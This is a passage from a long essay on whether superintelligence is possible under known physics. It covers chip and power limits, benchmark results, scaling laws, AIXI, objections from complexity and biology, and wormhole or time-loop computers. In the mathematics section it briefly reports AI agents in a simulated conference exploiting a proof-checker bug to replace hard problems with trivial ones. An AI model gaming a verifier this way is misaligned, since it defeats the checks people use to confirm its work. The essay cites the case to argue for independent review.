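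By that standard, 28,000 wafers would be easy to make. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the number rises to 2.8 million, which is between the two cases. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and matching that with today's chips would take 3 to 28 billion wafers. They are very unsure of this estimate, and give an 80% chance that AI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and ten thousand times as much. Their judgement about a billion wafers also concerns what investors would pay for by 2043. A slower programme could build the same factories and still satisfy the known-physics claim.

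Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that manufacturers will be able to supply the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 to 400 million. At 20% utilization, 100 million H100s would perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second, or 20 million brain-equivalents at that precision. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same chips would equal 200,000 brains, and the low end of the projection would equal only 40,000. Chip output could therefore fall short in 2030 if this fairly high estimate of the brain's computation is right, even though the electricity would be available.

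Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in production: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. The IEA reports that a shortage of this memory has since developed and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. A new chip factory typically takes two to four years to build and equip. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* allows three to five years of planning for new power stations. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Companies can avoid some of these delays by paying more, and none of the delays would be permanent.

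Metals could limit larger machines. If a data centre and its power connections contain 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a rough but plausible figure, the 71-megawatt machine would need about 2,000 tonnes. Data centres using all the world's present electricity would need about 110 million tonnes, nearly five years of output from the world's copper mines. The IEA also warns that some power electronics depend on critical minerals from a few producers, notably China, and that trade restrictions have targeted them. Such shortages arise because the mines and refineries are concentrated in a few places, and other countries could build their own in time.

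The panels in the sunlight row would need far more material. A three-millimetre glass cover over their 30 million square kilometres would weigh about 230 billion tonnes, more than fifty times the weight of the cement the world makes in a year.

As chips become more energy-efficient, the amount of computing on Earth depends less on power and more on how many chips factories can make. If engineers reached the CMOS limit but each chip still performed only Rubin's rated number of operations per second, it would take 3.8 billion chips to use the data centres' 55 gigawatts. Today, 22 million Rubins would use that much power.

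## Whether more computing yields more intelligence

A 100-megawatt site of AI chips performs as many operations per second on a useless program as on one that proves theorems, so we cannot tell from physics whether engineers can turn computing into intelligence. The evidence that they can is that AI systems have improved quickly with more computing and better algorithms, and that the human level has no special significance in a mathematical theory of ideal learning. Both are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested a machine against ten thousand experts.

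### Three tests of AI systems

AI tests wear out quickly because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting many tests on one scale, a method that Genewein and colleagues call "benchmark stitching". It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI, which produces the index, looks for the values that best fit all the scores together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

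The best model scored 126 in March 2023 and 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026. Since late 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The scale is based on comparing models with one another, so no score on it corresponds to beating ten thousand experts.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are for different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath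 problems. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of learning. The model has to play unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. The best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ by harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores.

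None of these tests comes close to measuring superintelligence as defined. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, and people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, so a perfect score on either would only match what people can do. Genewein and colleagues regard designing a practical test for general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

### Machine results in mathematics

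Problems that experts have tried and failed to solve make a better comparison. Some machine solutions to such problems are easy to verify. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and a computer tests them, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, known since 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by writing out the terms.

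The most famous recent result is harder to judge. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, at which point the equations for the flow break down. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a million-dollar prize. Genewein and colleagues say the proof is for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force also acts on the fluid.

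According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof together and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words. Ten thousand people each writing 10,000 words a day would take nearly three years to write that much. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

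Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. The same week, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

A Lean check is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. Nothing suggests that this happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, but the example shows why independent review matters.

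In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that an AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers. Both said the proof checker Lean had confirmed their proofs. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that no person had yet fully analysed them. Two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are helping organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

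There is good reason to wait for such reviews. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The mathematician who runs the list of problems had marked them "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

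If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it will be the closest any machine has come to the performance that defines superintelligence, because a whole field had worked on the problem for decades. But it would still be one result in one subject, and mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check an attempt immediately and the work needs no laboratory.

### How much comes from computing

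AI systems improve partly because companies use more computing and partly because researchers find algorithms that need less of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate three yearly growth factors from the past decade. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times more on them, and better algorithms reach the same score with about a third of the computing. Together these multiply effective compute by

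1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

a year, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and better chips for 17%. A more recent estimate puts the algorithmic gain at a factor of six, which would raise the share from algorithms to 58%.

These shares are less exact than they look. The factor for algorithms measures how much less computing a newer method needs to reach an old score, so it does not show that the method could have reached a new score without more computing. Researchers also need a lot of computing to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The ARC-AGI-3 result is a clearer example of a software gain, because the same model scored 37 percentage points higher with a different harness, although the second harness may also have used more computing.

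The split matters for the known-physics claim because the three factors have different limits. Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold every year for long, and ordinary chips may become only about 100 to 200 times more energy-efficient. Algorithms have no known limit close to today's level, though estimates of the remaining gain, such as Forethought's, are very uncertain.

### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a model's performance changes with its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. For language models the usual measure is loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. A simple scaling law is

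L = L₀ × (C/C₀)^(−0.05)

where L₀ is the loss at computing C₀, and L is the loss at computing C. The exponent is close to one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computing, about a million times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes six years.

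Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so returns that diminish this steeply don't necessarily rule out rapid progress. In the fourteen months between the two FrontierMath scores, the score rose from about 5% to nearly 98%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about 15-fold in that time, and loss would have fallen by only 13% according to the formula. Part of the gain in score came from methods the formula doesn't account for, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

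Small improvements in accuracy per step also greatly improve success on long tasks. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and never corrects its mistakes, it finishes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. If it makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps, it does so 90% of the time.

Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models remarkably well in some cases and failed in others. Giving today's models more computing to work on a single question helps at first, but the benefit soon levels off. Scaling laws are good evidence that ten times more computing will help, but weak evidence about a billion times more, because nobody has measured anything over that range.

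### AIXI and the theoretical upper bound

The theory of ideal learning approaches the question from the other end. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable tasks:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) V

The sum runs over every environment that a program could produce. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

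Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It works as follows:

1. It treats every program as a possible description of the world, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. After each observation, it lowers the weight of programs that predicted something else.
3. It works out what each possible plan would earn in each of the remaining worlds.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, and then repeats the process.

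No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs never stop, and no method can do that for every program. A version that limits the programs' length and running time is computable but far too slow to be practical, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to test. With 10²⁰ times as much computing, a brute-force search could consider programs only 66 bits longer, or about eight letters of text.

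Cleverer approximations search a much narrower class of programs. One from 2011 learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being given the rules, which is still far short of outperforming experts.

The theory shows that intelligence, on this definition, can rise well past the human level, and that suitable algorithms improve with more computing. It does not show how much computing any particular level requires. Most of the environments in the average are also nothing like our world, so a system with a high score might not do well here.

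Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, think the theory gives some support to current methods, because training a large model to predict text from across the internet can be seen as roughly approximating how AIXI predicts. They describe the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

### Advantages of digital minds and routes beyond the human level

According to Genewein and colleagues, a machine as capable as one good expert would have several advantages that grow with more computing. It could read, write and think faster, and hold far more in memory. It could also move to better hardware, copy itself exactly and share what each copy learned.

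Humans have no equivalent to copying a trained model or merging what its copies learn. Training a specialist takes decades, and the specialist's knowledge is lost when they die. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy in 80 seconds. Developers can also combine the weight changes from copies that work on different problems, so each copy benefits from what the others learned.

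Machines may be at a disadvantage if they don't need to simplify. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine with far more bandwidth might never develop such models.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel:

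| Route | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing | Returns may diminish too fast |
| New methods | Algorithms quite unlike today's | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Collectives | Very many human-level machines working together | Copies may add little to one another |
| Self-improvement | AI that speeds up AI research | The process may explode or fizzle out |

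Reaching superintelligence through collectives depends least on new ideas, since people already form organisations that achieve more than any member could. But human groups gain a lot from their members' different skills, and it is an open question how far copies of one model could benefit in the same way.

Self-improvement could slow because research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the researchers were AI systems whose number grew with effective compute, at tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase would take about 15 months. The systems would also need reliable ways to measure their own progress. Beyond the human level, people could no longer judge the work directly, and automatic judges can be flawed, as the proof-checker bug shows.

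### The objection from computational complexity

Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could not solve large ones by trying every possibility. If most problems that matter are like this, an enormous increase in computing would let a machine solve only slightly larger ones.

The essayist Gwern Branwen answered this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but real problems rarely require exact answers and are rarely the worst case. A program described in 2012 solved a planning problem with about 20 million on-off variables in 14.5 seconds by exploiting the problem's structure. Programs have also found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest.

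Some problems do not offer such shortcuts. Cipher designers try to remove every pattern an attacker could use, and a superintelligence might be unable to break a good cipher. It also could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching too many positions. These limits apply to people as well as to any machine, so they do not prevent a machine from outperforming people.

The argument also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern counters with a 2016 chess program whose rating gave it an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If it won 94% of games, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

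Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, applied the argument to AI that designs AI. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing. His argument is a fair one against improvement that speeds up forever, but superintelligence does not require that.

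The barriers may also be lower than experts thought. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting switches to satisfy a list of rules that each involve three switches. It holds that, in the worst case, each extra switch multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor above one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the work needed by OpenAI's claimed algorithm grows more slowly than that, but still too fast to settle whether P equals NP. The practical effect would be very small for now because the method needs so much computing.

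Even so, much of what computer scientists believe about hard problems is conjecture. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look if the claimed disproof holds, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

### Whether a program can find anything new

Other critics think that no program could be generally intelligent, however much computing it had. Penrose, for example, argues this from Gödel's theorem. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue it from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They focus on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an object offers to someone with a goal. An engine block can drive a car, hold down paper or crack a coconut.

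Their argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can only deduce consequences from the categories its designers gave it.
4. So a program cannot find truly new uses, and cannot be generally intelligent.

The third step is the weak one, because a program does not need a list of uses if it can represent the world in enough detail for new ones to appear. Twenty-six letters are a fixed set of categories, but they are enough to write books that nobody has thought of. In a simulation of hard edges and brittle shells, a hard edge could crack a coconut even if the programmer had never considered that use.

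Roli and colleagues reply that such novelty is only a new combination of old parts. They also object that a robot that stumbled on the right use by accident could not know it was making progress. But a person's discoveries are also new arrangements of existing brain cells, and animals learn much by trial and error. If Deutsch is right that a computer can imitate any physical object, some program could find whatever uses a brain finds. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable, but they do not identify a physical process that would make it uncomputable.

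They also argue that programs cannot want anything because their designers choose their goals, whereas an organism maintains itself and so has needs of its own. Jaeger develops this contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still says the difference lies in judging which problems are worth solving. A machine that pursued only the goals people gave it could still be superintelligent, even if the difference is important.

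Roli and colleagues add that an AI's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. An informal reply on LessWrong, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argues that training builds a language model's weights from experience, so the weights are a record of such a history.

The paper's concessions make it a weaker objection to the known-physics claim than its title suggests. Roli and colleagues allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and that machines built from living cells, which would still use known physics, might escape the limits they describe. They also accept that if nobody could distinguish real agency from a good imitation, their argument might have no practical importance, though they do not believe this is the case.

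In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Rapaport says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted. He makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) about a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport thinks they show only that such a model is impossible in practice with present mathematics.

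Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, raises a more modest version of the worry that is harder to dismiss. He suggests that systems trained on human writing may be unable to form new basic concepts. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, however many it read. The writers of those texts could not have done so either without centuries of observation, so the example may show a lack of data more than a defect in programs. If Lerchner is right, a superintelligence might have to learn from instruments and experiments as well as from text.

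### Waiting for experiments

Experiments take time, and a faster mind does not make cells grow sooner. If a fraction w of a project consists of unavoidable waiting, and a machine does the rest k times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Suppose that two years of a ten-year project are spent waiting. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than people would still take just over two years, finishing only about five times faster. The definition of superintelligence roughly requires it to finish in one year, so waiting must take up less than a tenth of the original ten years.

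A superintelligence could spend less time waiting for results by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and replacing some with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough over long periods. A trial of a drug for a slowly progressing disease may have to follow patients for years. No machine could meet the speed requirement in such fields, so the definition makes sense only if the requirement excludes time spent waiting for results.

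This is a limit on what intelligence can achieve, which is easily confused with a limit on intelligence itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long development would take. For example, if a billion machines as good as the best human experts could build molecular machinery within a few years, then smarter machines could too.

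A superintelligence would be no less intelligent for needing a long time to build what it designs. For example, it might take an afternoon to design the tools for making Drexler's rod logic, and then need thirty years of laboratory work to build them.

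## Machines that would need unknown physics, such as wormholes

Some proposed computers would need things that nobody has observed. One would send data back in time through a wormhole, and another would run forever outside a black hole while its user fell in. Both are based on solutions of Einstein's equations, but a solution is not evidence that what it describes exists. Superintelligence does not depend on either machine, because ordinary chips would work just as well if both were impossible.

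### What holds a wormhole open

A wormhole is a tunnel between two places that can be much shorter than the route through ordinary space. General relativity describes how matter and energy bend space and time, and Ludwig Flamm found a wormhole solution to its equations within a year of Einstein completing the theory. Nothing can travel through this kind of wormhole because it pinches shut before even light can cross it.

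In 1985 the astronomer Carl Sagan asked Kip Thorne, a physicist at Caltech, to check the science in his novel *Contact*. In *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel*, Morris and Thorne (1988) first described a wormhole that a person could cross safely, then used Einstein's equations to calculate what it would have to contain. One of their examples has a throat ten metres in radius, and a traveller moving at 60 metres per second could cross the wormhole in about an hour.

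The material in the throat would be under a tension of

τ = c⁴/(8πGr²)

where G is the gravitational constant and r is the throat's radius. For ten metres this is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ pascals, more than 10³¹ times what strong steel can bear. A wider throat needs less tension, but even at a radius of three kilometres it would equal the pressure at the centre of the heaviest neutron stars.

The tension must also exceed the material's energy density, which includes the energy of its mass. (A pascal is one joule per cubic metre, so the two are comparable.) Steel contains about 7 × 10²⁰ joules per cubic metre and breaks at roughly 10⁹, so it falls short by a factor of nearly a trillion. A traveller crossing the throat at speed v would measure an energy density of

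ε′ = γ²(ε − τ) + τ

where ε is the density measured by someone at rest and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If τ is greater than ε, this becomes negative at high enough speeds. In the ten-metre example τ is twice ε, so anyone travelling faster than 71% of the speed of light would measure negative energy. Physicists call such material exotic matter.

The physicist Don Page pointed out that a traversable wormhole of any shape needs negative energy. Light rays draw together as they enter one mouth and spread apart as they leave the other. The gravity of ordinary matter can only draw them together, so something in the throat has to repel them.

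### Negative energy in quantum theory

Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy. Fields fluctuate even in empty space, and physicists count the energy of empty space as zero. A region where the fluctuations are weaker than in empty space therefore has negative energy. Two metal plates very close together should create such a region, and experimenters have measured the force that pulls the plates together, known as the Casimir effect.

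For plates a micrometre apart, the predicted energy density between them is about −4 × 10⁻⁴ joules per cubic metre. The tension in the ten-metre wormhole is about 10⁴⁴ times larger in magnitude. The plates' mass also contains far more positive energy than there is negative energy between them. Lasers can produce "squeezed" light, whose energy density alternates between negative and positive but is positive on average.

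Klinkhammer (1992) explains that only matter that breaks an averaged version of the energy rule could keep a large wormhole open. The negative energy must therefore outweigh the positive along a path through the wormhole, so brief or local negative energy is not enough. In the 1990s, Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman showed that, for simple quantum fields, the more negative the energy is, the less time it can last.

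The amount of exotic matter needed would also be a problem. Morris and Thorne describe a wormhole whose exotic matter is confined to a thin layer. By their equations, a throat one metre in radius would need negative energy equivalent to hundreds of times the Earth's mass. Later designs need less, but nobody knows how to collect any useful amount.

Some wormholes may need only known particles. In 2018 Juan Maldacena and colleagues found a solution in which quantum fields supply the negative energy, and a version of it might fit the Standard Model. But that version would be smaller than an atomic nucleus, and going through it would take longer than going around, so it couldn't serve as a shortcut or a time machine.

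Making a wormhole might be impossible even with enough exotic matter, because it would require changing how space is connected. Morris and Thorne imagined a very advanced civilisation finding a tiny wormhole, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, among the quantum fluctuations of space and enlarging it. They stressed that this was speculation, because no one has the theory of quantum gravity needed to analyse it. They also did not know whether a wormhole would be stable.

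### From a wormhole to a time machine

Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever showed later in 1988 that a single wormhole would be enough to make a time machine. Suppose one mouth stays on Earth while a spaceship takes the other on a round trip at 99.5% of the speed of light, leaving in 2100 and returning in 2110. A clock moving at that speed runs at a tenth of the normal rate, so a clock beside the travelling mouth reads 2101 when the ship returns.

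Measured through the wormhole, the two mouths are still only a short distance apart, and clocks beside them agree. Someone who enters the returned mouth in 2110 therefore comes out of the other one in 2101. They could not use the wormhole to reach any date before the mouth's trip began.

According to the science fiction magazine Analog, this work had a serious purpose, since asking what would prevent time machines might suggest how a future theory of quantum gravity would restrict wormholes. Stephen Hawking later proposed that the laws of physics always prevent time machines, perhaps because quantum fluctuations would build up and destroy a wormhole just before it became one, but nobody has proved this.

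### What a computer could do with a time loop

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, give two reasons why we could not use one to compute anything quickly just by running a program for a thousand years and sending the answer back to the start. The user could receive the answer and then change the question, creating a paradox. The computer would also still have to do a thousand years of work, so the loop would change only when the user saw the result.

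In 1991 David Deutsch proposed a rule that avoids such paradoxes. Whatever state enters the past must be the same as the state that later leaves for the past, and the state may be a matter of probability. Take a man who, if he is born, goes back and kills his grandfather. If p is the probability that he is born, then

p = 1 − p

so p is ½. He is born half the time, which leads to his grandfather being killed half the time, which is consistent.

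This rule would let a computer find an answer without searching through the possibilities. Suppose a safe has four possible codes, 0 to 3, and only 2 opens it. A machine receives a code from the future, tries it, and sends a code back in time. If the code worked, the machine sends the same one. If it failed, the machine sends the next one, with 0 following 3. It would therefore send 1 after receiving 0, 2 after receiving 1, and 0 after receiving 3. Only 2 is sent back unchanged, so it is the only code the machine can consistently receive, and the machine has to make only one test. It would still need only one test for a lock with 200 on-off switches, which has about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

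Aaronson and Watrous showed that if each trip round the loop allowed only a modest amount of computing, such computers could solve the problems in a class called PSPACE and no others. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. One example is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n-by-n Go board. A computer can answer this by examining one line of play at a time and reusing its memory, but the number of lines grows enormously with the size of the board.

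A three-step program shows how a loop solves such problems. The program passes through states A, B and C, and answers "yes" at C. The loop carries the program's current state and one answer bit, and the machine does a single step on each trip:

1. If it receives A, it sends B and leaves the answer bit alone.
2. If it receives B, it sends C and leaves the answer bit alone.
3. If it receives C, it sets the answer bit to 1, for "yes", and sends A.

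An equal mixture of A, B and C returns unchanged, although no single state does. The answer bit in that mixture must be 1, because any 0 would become 1 at C. Reading the bit therefore gives the program's answer, even though the machine ran only one step. The same method works for a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

Aaronson and Watrous also proved that these computers could do no more than this. An ordinary computer without a time loop can find the same answer by starting from any state and repeating the machine's step until the states must be cycling. It stores only the current state and a counter, so it needs little memory, but it may need an astronomical amount of time. Aaronson and Watrous showed that the same limit applies to quantum computers, so a quantum computer with a time loop would have no advantage over an ordinary computer with one.

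A time loop of this kind would therefore make computers much faster without letting them compute anything uncomputable. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) considers loops with no limit on their size, which could also let computers determine whether any given program ever stops.

Even the smaller loops might help with intelligence. A PSPACE machine could find the shortest program that reproduces a set of observations within a fixed amount of memory, a task close to what makes AIXI so hard to run. But nobody has tested Deutsch's rule on a real time loop. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a rival rule that also avoids paradoxes but appears to give computers less power.

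### A computer that runs for ever

Gábor Etesi and István Németi described a more powerful machine in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002). It would perform hypercomputation, as a device based on Penrose's uncomputable process would. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) explains the arrangement, in which a computer orbits a slowly rotating black hole and its user falls in. It would work like this:

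1. The computer checks even numbers one after another, looking for one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it sends the user a signal.
2. The user crosses the black hole's outer horizon and falls towards a second horizon inside it.
3. In Einstein's equations, an infinite amount of time passes for the computer before the user reaches the inner horizon, but only a finite amount passes for the user.
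4. If a signal has arrived by then, such a number exists. If not, there is none.

*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* explains that ordinary computers can only partly solve problems such as whether a program will ever stop. A computer can confirm that a program stops by running it, but running it for any finite time cannot confirm that it never will.

The main obstacle is that light falling in from outside would gain energy without limit as it approached the inner horizon. Morris and Thorne thought this would almost certainly turn the region into a singularity. They acknowledged that the calculations covered only small disturbances, and physicists still debate how destructive the region would be. A conjecture called strong cosmic censorship holds, roughly, that realistic starting conditions always determine what happens next. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose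 formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) connects the conjecture with these computers, because they need spacetimes in which starting conditions do not always determine what happens next.

The computer would also need unlimited energy and memory. If Hawking was right that black holes evaporate, one with the Sun's mass would disappear after about 10⁶⁷ years, which is long enough to check a great many numbers but not all of them. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* also objects that most widely accepted models of quantum gravity treat space and time as grainy, but this objection is less certain because the paper cites evidence against graininess.

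Even a working machine would be no use to anyone on Earth, because the nearest known black hole is about 1,500 light-years away and the user could never return or send the answer back.

### The 2022 "wormhole" on a quantum chip

In November 2022 physicists announced that they had observed the behaviour of a traversable wormhole on Sycamore, Google's quantum processor (Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2022, *Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor*). They said the experiment had not created any rupture in spacetime.

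The experiment relied on holographic duality, a mathematical correspondence between some quantum systems without gravity and systems with gravity. The SYK model, one such gravity-free system, was too complicated for the chip, so the team used machine learning to find a much simpler version. The circuit used nine qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and 164 two-qubit gates.

The team prepared two linked copies of the simplified system, "left" and "right", and swapped a qubit into the left one. The qubit's information spread through the left copy. The team then applied an interaction between the copies and measured how much information had reached the right one. More got through when the interaction had the sign that corresponds to negative energy in the gravitational description, as expected if negative energy were holding a wormhole open.

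The information moved between two parts of one chip through gates that the team applied, not through a shortcut in space. Jafferis and colleagues accept that quantum teleportation describes the result equally well. The gravitational description applies to a different kind of spacetime from ours, and the match becomes exact only with infinitely many qubits. An ordinary computer could simulate the whole experiment, so the experiment provided no new computing power.

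Other physicists doubted that the simplified system behaved like gravity at all. Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023), in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, found that, unlike the SYK model, it did not settle down after a disturbance. Individual measurements kept swinging back and forth, and only their average faded smoothly. The system also resembled the SYK model only for the two inputs used in its training. One supposed sign of gravity appeared just as strongly when they replaced the learned numbers with random ones.

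Jafferis and Zlokapa (2023) replied in *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"* that the system did settle at the relevant time, when the teleportation took place, and that the objections concerned situations outside the experiment. The critics' test with random numbers is hard to dismiss, because a sign that appears in random systems is weak evidence of gravity. But both sides were arguing about a mathematical resemblance, not whether a tunnel had opened.

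### Kurzweil and the speed of light

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that wormholes might let intelligence spread through the universe faster than light. Without such a shortcut, even a superintelligence would spread slowly, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

Before a wormhole could give access to a distant place, someone would have to take one mouth there at less than the speed of light. Time dilation could shorten the wait. If a ship carried a mouth to a star 1,000 light-years away fast enough for only one year to pass on board, people at home could step through the wormhole after one year and come out at the star. They would arrive about 1,000 years after the ship left, as measured outside the wormhole.

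Wormholes would matter for colonising the galaxy, but not for building a superintelligence on Earth. Light covers a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, so a wormhole could save a computer here very little time.

### Four grades of proposal

These proposals differ in what is missing, which is more useful to know than how strange they sound:

| Grade | What is missing | Example |
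|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated technology | Only more of it, or a lower price | A data centre full of AI chips |
| Known physics without a manufacturing route | Tools to build it | Drexler's rod logic |
| Solution of accepted equations that needs unobserved ingredients | Evidence that the ingredients exist, and tools to use them | A traversable wormhole |
| Conflict with established theory | An error in a well-tested law | A room-temperature chip that erases 10²² bits per joule |

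The grades describe present evidence, so a proposal can change grade, as quantum computing did when laboratories built small machines. The black-hole computer gets the same grade as the wormhole because nobody has observed the inner horizon it needs, although astronomers have observed black holes. Penrose's uncomputable collapse is harder to grade. It would change quantum theory instead of using one of its solutions, but it concerns a part of the theory that physicists still dispute.

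### What each extra unknown does to the odds

The probability of a claim with several requirements is the chance that the first holds, times the chance that the second holds if the first does, and so on. The table applies this to the claim that people could reach superintelligence by building a wormhole time machine. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The first five requirements each get a 50% chance in one column and 10% in the other. The last gets 90% in both, since a time loop might make intelligence easier to program.

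| Requirement | Chance so far, at 50% each | Chance so far, at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Enough negative energy can exist in one place | 50% | 10% |
| Engineers could use it to make a stable wormhole | 25% | 1% |
| The wormhole could become a time machine without collapsing | 12.5% | 0.1% |
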